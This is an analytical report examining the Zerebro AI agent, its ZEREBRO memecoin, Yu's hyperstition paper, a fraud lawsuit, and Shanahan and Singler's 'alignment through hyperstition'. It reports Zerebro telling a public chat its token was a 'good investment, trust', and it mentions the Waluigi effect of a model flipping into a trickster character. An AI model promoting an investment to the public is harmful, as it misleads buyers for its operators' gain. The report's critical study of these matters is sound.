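Suppose a token has a supply of one billion, of which 200 million are in a pool with $20,000. The price is $0.0001 and the market capitalisation is $100,000. If buyers add $180,000, the pool holds $200,000, and the number of tokens in it must fall to 20 million to keep the product of the two amounts constant. The price is now $0.01, and the market capitalisation has risen by $9.9 million to $10 million. These are not ZEREBRO's numbers, but they show how a small group of buyers can produce a valuation that looks like widespread belief in the token.

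Even a large, active market would be weak evidence for Yu's claim. A memecoin has almost no earnings, so its price depends mainly on what people expect others to pay. When those expectations rise, the price rises almost by definition. The evidence would be much stronger if a fiction changed something that doesn't consist of expectations. Cyberspace is an example, since computer networks keep working whether or not anyone finds the idea exciting.

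The token's later fall from almost $700 million to $6 million, a drop of more than 99%, doesn't refute Yu either. Land said that a loss of confidence works the same way as a gain, in reverse, and Alea Research also warned that the feedback "goes both ways". But if both a rise and a crash fit the theory, we can't tell from the price alone whether it is right.

Yu can fairly reply that the money was real. Some people presumably made or lost a lot of it because of Zerebro's strange jokes. But that is true only if the posts moved the price, and several other things could have moved it.

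One possible explanation for ZEREBRO's rise is the general enthusiasm for AI tokens. Fartcoin, which an unidentified person launched on pump.fun after an AI chatbot came up with the idea, reached a market value of $1 billion in December 2024, according to Fortune. Zerebro's memory store and unusual training text can't explain Fartcoin's rise. If most tokens with an AI story were going up, ZEREBRO might have gone up even with a much duller agent.

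People also promoted the token. The founders gave interviews, and Alea Research published an investment case for ZEREBRO while disclosing that its staff might own some of the tokens it discussed. TokenRadar says exchange listings made the token more widely available. Yu doesn't report who held it at launch or whether insiders were trading. AMBCrypto linked a later surge to leveraged bets from two wallets.

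Separating these causes would have been possible. Yu could have had Zerebro write promotional posts at set times and published a random half of them. For the hour after each scheduled time, the relevant quantity is

extra return = ZEREBRO's return − average return of similar AI tokens

If Zerebro's posts raised the token's price, the extra return should be higher on average when a post went out than when Yu held one back. The subtraction removes most of the general rally, and choosing at random when to post stops the founders from posting only when good news is due. A positive result would not prove hyperstition, since ordinary advertising also raises demand. To prove hyperstition, Yu would need to show that buyers' response made the story itself more true.

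### The art sales and other effects

Yu's experiment on selling art could have given some evidence from outside the token market. The plan was to monitor the pictures' sales, prices and reception. Yu reports that Zerebro "autonomously minted and sold numerous NFTs" and concludes that AI agents have the potential to influence financial markets. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* does not give the number of sales, the prices or the number of buyers.

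The timing is also unclear. Alea Research says Zerebro moved into NFTs from November, with one collection on Polygon and another on Solana, but Yu had already reported completed sales in October. Zerebro may have sold earlier pieces, or Alea may be slightly wrong about the month. Dated sales figures would have settled the timing but not why people bought the pictures, since owners of the token might collect them in the hope of supporting its price.

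Yu never says which fiction became real. It could be that the ZEREBRO token was valuable, which buyers could make true by buying it. It could also be that Zerebro was an independent AI artist with its own career, which would be a more interesting case. Alea Research mentions music on Spotify and ZerePy, an open-source toolkit that the team released for building similar agents. If money or attention from the token made these possible, the story helped produce something besides the token's price, much as Land says happened with cyberspace. But Alea doesn't trace the funding, and programmers often release toolkits without a story like this behind them.

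## How crypto and AI commentators received the paper

Some crypto writers took Yu's paper as a reason to buy the ZEREBRO token. Alea Research went furthest, calling hyperstition Zerebro's business model. It argued that Zerebro's stories attract attention, the attention brings in buyers, and the demand strengthens the story. Alea called this "narrative superfluidity", apparently meaning that a good story can turn into money very quickly. On this view, buying ZEREBRO is a bet that Zerebro will stay interesting, which Alea admitted is "not a rational bet in traditional terms".

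Alea also borrowed the term "hallucination yield" from the commentator GoodAlexander. It means how well a model's stranger output triggers deep human impulses, such as belief in an intelligence beyond our own. Alea calls it a measure but gives no unit or method, so nobody could compare Zerebro's yield with another agent's.

Alea credited the paper with "scientific rigor" and repeated the claim that retrieval prevents model collapse, without asking how adding text to a prompt could protect a model's weights. Alea also described Zerebro as "maximizing entropy", though *Memes, Markets, and Machines* rules out "direct entropic training".

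Alea's investment case rested on expected income from software, fashion and music as well as on stories. Under a scheme called "listen to burn", money from Zerebro's music would go towards buying tokens and destroying them, which should raise the price of the rest. But Zerebro's mixtape had only a little over 20,000 plays on Spotify, according to the sponsored article in Blockworks. At $0.004 a play, a commonly quoted rate, those plays would earn about $80. The same article valued the token at more than $400 million. Alea conceded that even destroying the entire supply would create no value without demand.

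Alea advised readers to start with a small amount and get out quickly if the jokes stopped working, because the loop could reverse. It said it had no commercial relationship with Zerebro and that nobody had paid for its report. Its disclosure about staff holdings covers the people who worked on the analysis but doesn't show whether anyone held ZEREBRO, or how much.

### Magazine, podcast and paid coverage

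421's *What Shall We Do Tonight, Zerebro?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from December 2024, calls the project "truly fascinating" and refers readers to Yu's paper for details. The writer repeats the claim about human entropy but compares the memory store to a self-defence system against becoming boring. This is arguably a better description than Yu's, since being boring is a property of Zerebro's posts rather than its weights.

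The English text of the article changes some of the ideas, rendering hyperstition as "ultra-history" and treating the Infinite Backrooms, which are transcripts, as a metaphor for the size of Zerebro's databases. The writer is clearer about why people liked AI memecoins, saying they offered "the best possible UX: making money" (UX means user experience). That is a simpler explanation for ZEREBRO's rise than hyperstition. The article ends by warning readers not to invest money they can't afford to lose.

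Yu and Cortes also appeared together on Bankless, a crypto podcast, in January 2025. The episode notes describe Zerebro as an agent that "transcends mere GPT wrappers". "GPT wrapper" is a dismissive term for a program that adds little to an OpenAI model, but it is also the name of the first module in Yu's list of Zerebro's core modules. The notes also describe Zerebro as creating its token by "hijacking Jeffy's computer", whereas the paper describes a planned launch for which Zerebro received a wallet. The longest segment, at almost 12 minutes, covers the token's backstory and uses. None of the segment titles mentions model collapse or hyperstition.

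The sponsored Blockworks article is advertising rather than a favourable review. It presents Zerebro as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its main analogy is that AGI is like electricity, which needed inventions such as the lightbulb to become useful, and that Zerebro supplies the equivalent of the lightbulb. The article cites follower numbers, music streams, partnerships and the token's market capitalisation as evidence, but none of these measures progress towards AGI. Blockworks states at the end that it has not verified the content and does not endorse it.

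### Old technology with a token attached

Blockworks' own reporting was more critical. For *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging*, a reporter tried a range of agents and found that "many — though not all" were existing technology with a token attached. One was a chatbot playing a flatulent Roman emperor, and another recommended the token of a long-bankrupt crypto exchange.

Zerebro told a public Telegram chat that its own token was a "good investment, trust". This may be the plainest example of Zerebro trying to make a fiction real by stating it, though it also resembles an ordinary sales pitch. The reporter did like Zerebro's rap album, but noted that AI-made music wasn't new.

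Yu's paper largely supports the criticism, since other companies made most of Zerebro's main parts. Combining other people's tools can still be original, and most software is built this way. But Yu would need to show that the combination did something the parts couldn't, and the paper's experiments can't show this because they had no comparison system.

Alea answered this sort of criticism by arguing that a brand, unlike code, can't be copied. That may be a good reason to expect a token to hold its value, but it concedes most of the criticism of the technology.

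### Doubts about who wrote the posts

Other sceptics suspected that people were writing Zerebro's posts. According to Alea, "many" made this accusation because the code was not public and the posts sounded too natural for an AI. Alea called the accusation unfounded but gave no evidence against it.

Neither side had much evidence about whether a model or a person wrote the posts. Keeping code private is normal for a business, and by late 2024 language models could easily write a convincing strange tweet, but so could a person. Somebody might also have had the model write 50 posts and published the funniest, in which case their variety and humour would owe a lot to the person choosing them. This would matter for Yu's first claim, since a human editor can keep an account varied even when the model behind it repeats itself.

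The paper describes a logging system that records Zerebro's message history. Yu could have largely settled the question by publishing a month of those logs, with every draft and the time of each post, so that outsiders could see how many drafts the team threw away. Logs can be faked, so a live session in which strangers sent hundreds of messages and Zerebro answered each within seconds would have been better.

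### Beckwith's lawsuit

On 9 February 2026 Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian who had bought ZEREBRO, sued Yu and Cortes in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Beckwith wants to represent everyone who lost money on the token. The *Complaint for Damages* (2026), signed by the lawyer Max Burwick, accuses the founders of fraud, false advertising and breach of contract, among other things. The claims that follow are allegations.

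Beckwith alleges that the founders never had a functioning autonomous agent. The detailed version of the allegation is narrower, that people had to configure, script and supervise anything Zerebro appeared to do. This version is compatible with Zerebro being a real program whose owners exaggerated its independence. It is easier to believe, and would be enough to make Yu's descriptions of Zerebro misleading.

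Beckwith similarly alleges that the ZerePy toolkit's public code consisted of little more than placeholder files, but Alea reported that the released toolkit could post, reply and read a timeline. A programmer could check this by running the December 2024 version, though that wouldn't settle how Zerebro itself worked.

Beckwith also alleges that Yu made the project's white papers look like academic research, with diagrams, descriptions of the system's architecture and references to established concepts. These white papers presumably include *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, which Alea and 421 both call Zerebro's white paper, though the complaint doesn't mention model collapse or hyperstition. In the claim for breach of contract, Beckwith treats the white paper as one source of the terms on which people bought the token.

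There is nothing wrong with an outsider writing in an academic format unless the format makes readers trust content that doesn't deserve it. Here, the broken code and untraceable references support Beckwith's case. In Yu's favour, the paper was openly a draft.

#### The alleged trading

The most specific allegations are about trading. According to Beckwith, the wallet that created the token on 25 October 2024 bought 153,285,714 of the one billion tokens in the same transaction, before anyone else could buy. It eventually bought about 17% of the supply in total.

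Beckwith describes the cost as effectively zero, which is close to the truth. By pump.fun's standard settings, a new token starts with a price pool that behaves as if it held 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens. Prices follow the same constant-product rule as on Raydium, so someone who adds 5 SOL receives

1,073,000,000 × 5/35 = 153,285,714 tokens

which is exactly the number in the complaint. The first purchase therefore seems to have cost 5 SOL, or less than $1,000 at the time, before fees. At the token's peak of almost $700 million, the full 17% would have been worth nearly $120 million on paper. Yu's paper doesn't mention this purchase.

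The tokens then supposedly went to four other wallets, one of which received 70 million on 28 October. On 25 November, 230,000 of these passed through a chain of further wallets, and a single transaction split them equally among ten. Beckwith alleges that the ten wallets traded rapidly to make the market look busy, and that each made about $200,000. Even at the peak price, each wallet's share was worth only about $16,000, so a profit that large would have had to come from repeated trading or from other money. In total, Beckwith claims to have traced more than $12 million to exchanges and other services for moving funds. Beckwith's estimate that the founders took about $50 million is much less certain.

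Anyone can check the transfers on the public Solana ledger, but it doesn't record who owns a wallet. Beckwith argues that the tokens all trace back to the wallet that created them, that the ten wallets behaved identically and sent their proceeds to the same place, and that Cortes publicly identified a connected wallet as the development team's. Ten independent traders seem unlikely to have produced this pattern, but it is less clear whether both founders were behind it.

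If the ten wallets were the founders', this would also weaken Yu's second claim, that collective belief and herd behaviour drove the token's rise, because some of the apparent enthusiasm would have been the founders trading their own token. The ten wallets came too late to explain the $13 million valuation in the paper. But Beckwith alleges that another of the founders' wallets began supplying tokens to the Raydium exchange on 28 October, the day before Yu submitted the paper.

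#### The founders' response and Yu's later work

Searches turn up no formal answer from Yu or Cortes, and no ruling or settlement. Their defence is known only through their opponent, Beckwith, who reports that each founder accused the other of being behind the fraud. According to Beckwith, Yu blamed "third-party hackers" for some of the wallets, publicly identified others as Cortes's, and offered to testify about those. Beckwith replies that the wallets were part of a single network that both founders controlled.

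In May 2025 Yu allegedly staged his own death (ABA Journal, *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*), which gave people a reason to distrust his later work. An AI-written manifesto called *Physical Limits of Intelligence* appeared in late 2025, and its initials match PLOI, a token Yu promoted. Beckwith says none of the AI tokens Yu tried to develop in this period gained much traction, but Beckwith is a plaintiff and has an interest in saying so. Traders who ignored the tokens may also have been reacting to Yu's reputation without reading the manifesto.

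### AI researchers' own interest in hyperstition

It is unclear how many AI researchers have cited Yu's paper. Some were already interested in hyperstition for reasons unrelated to Zerebro. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Beth Singler of the University of Zurich, who had done fieldwork among new religious movements, examined two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, seven months before Yu's paper. They don't cite Yu, but their paper is dated November 2024, so they would hardly have had time to.

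The first conversation was 43,000 words long, and Shanahan brought up hyperstition in the last third. Claude suggested that its own existence might be partly a product of stories about AI, and imagined becoming "a kind of cybernetic shaman". Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character rather than reporting on an inner life. Shanahan had done a lot to shape that character, at one point telling Claude to dream itself into existence.

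They also describe "alignment through hyperstition", a way that stories could really change AI systems. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. A language model learns from its training text what sort of characters AIs can be. If people publish more stories about kind AIs, later models will train on them and be more inclined to play kind characters. Those models will then write more similar text, which still later models will train on.

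Yu's loop runs through people who read posts and buy tokens, whereas this one runs through training, so it changes the model's weights. It is also easier to test, because researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with extra stories about helpful AIs and the other with the same amount of unrelated fiction, and compare how they behave.

Shanahan and Singler did not run such an experiment. They take the conversations as evidence that models already tend to play benevolent AIs, but two conversations steered by one of the researchers are weak evidence. The second conversation became disturbing enough that Claude refused to continue until Shanahan persuaded it.

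Flooding the internet with positive stories about AI might also backfire. Shanahan and Singler note that some people in the online community around these experiments deliberately share sinister AI-written text, possibly because they believe uniform training text makes a model less capable. Some people also worry that a model trained to be good could flip into the opposite character, which is called the Waluigi effect after the trickster in the Mario games. On this view, a model that knows many characters, including tricksters, may be easier to steer towards good behaviour. This somewhat resembles Yu's faith in variety, but here the variety is in the training text, where it can affect the model's weights.

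Shanahan and Singler also discuss the GOAT coin, calling it "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". Before the coin existed, Truth Terminal had posted about "Goatseus Maximus" and promised to "keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence". A stranger then launched the coin, and its market capitalisation passed $500 million in just over a week.
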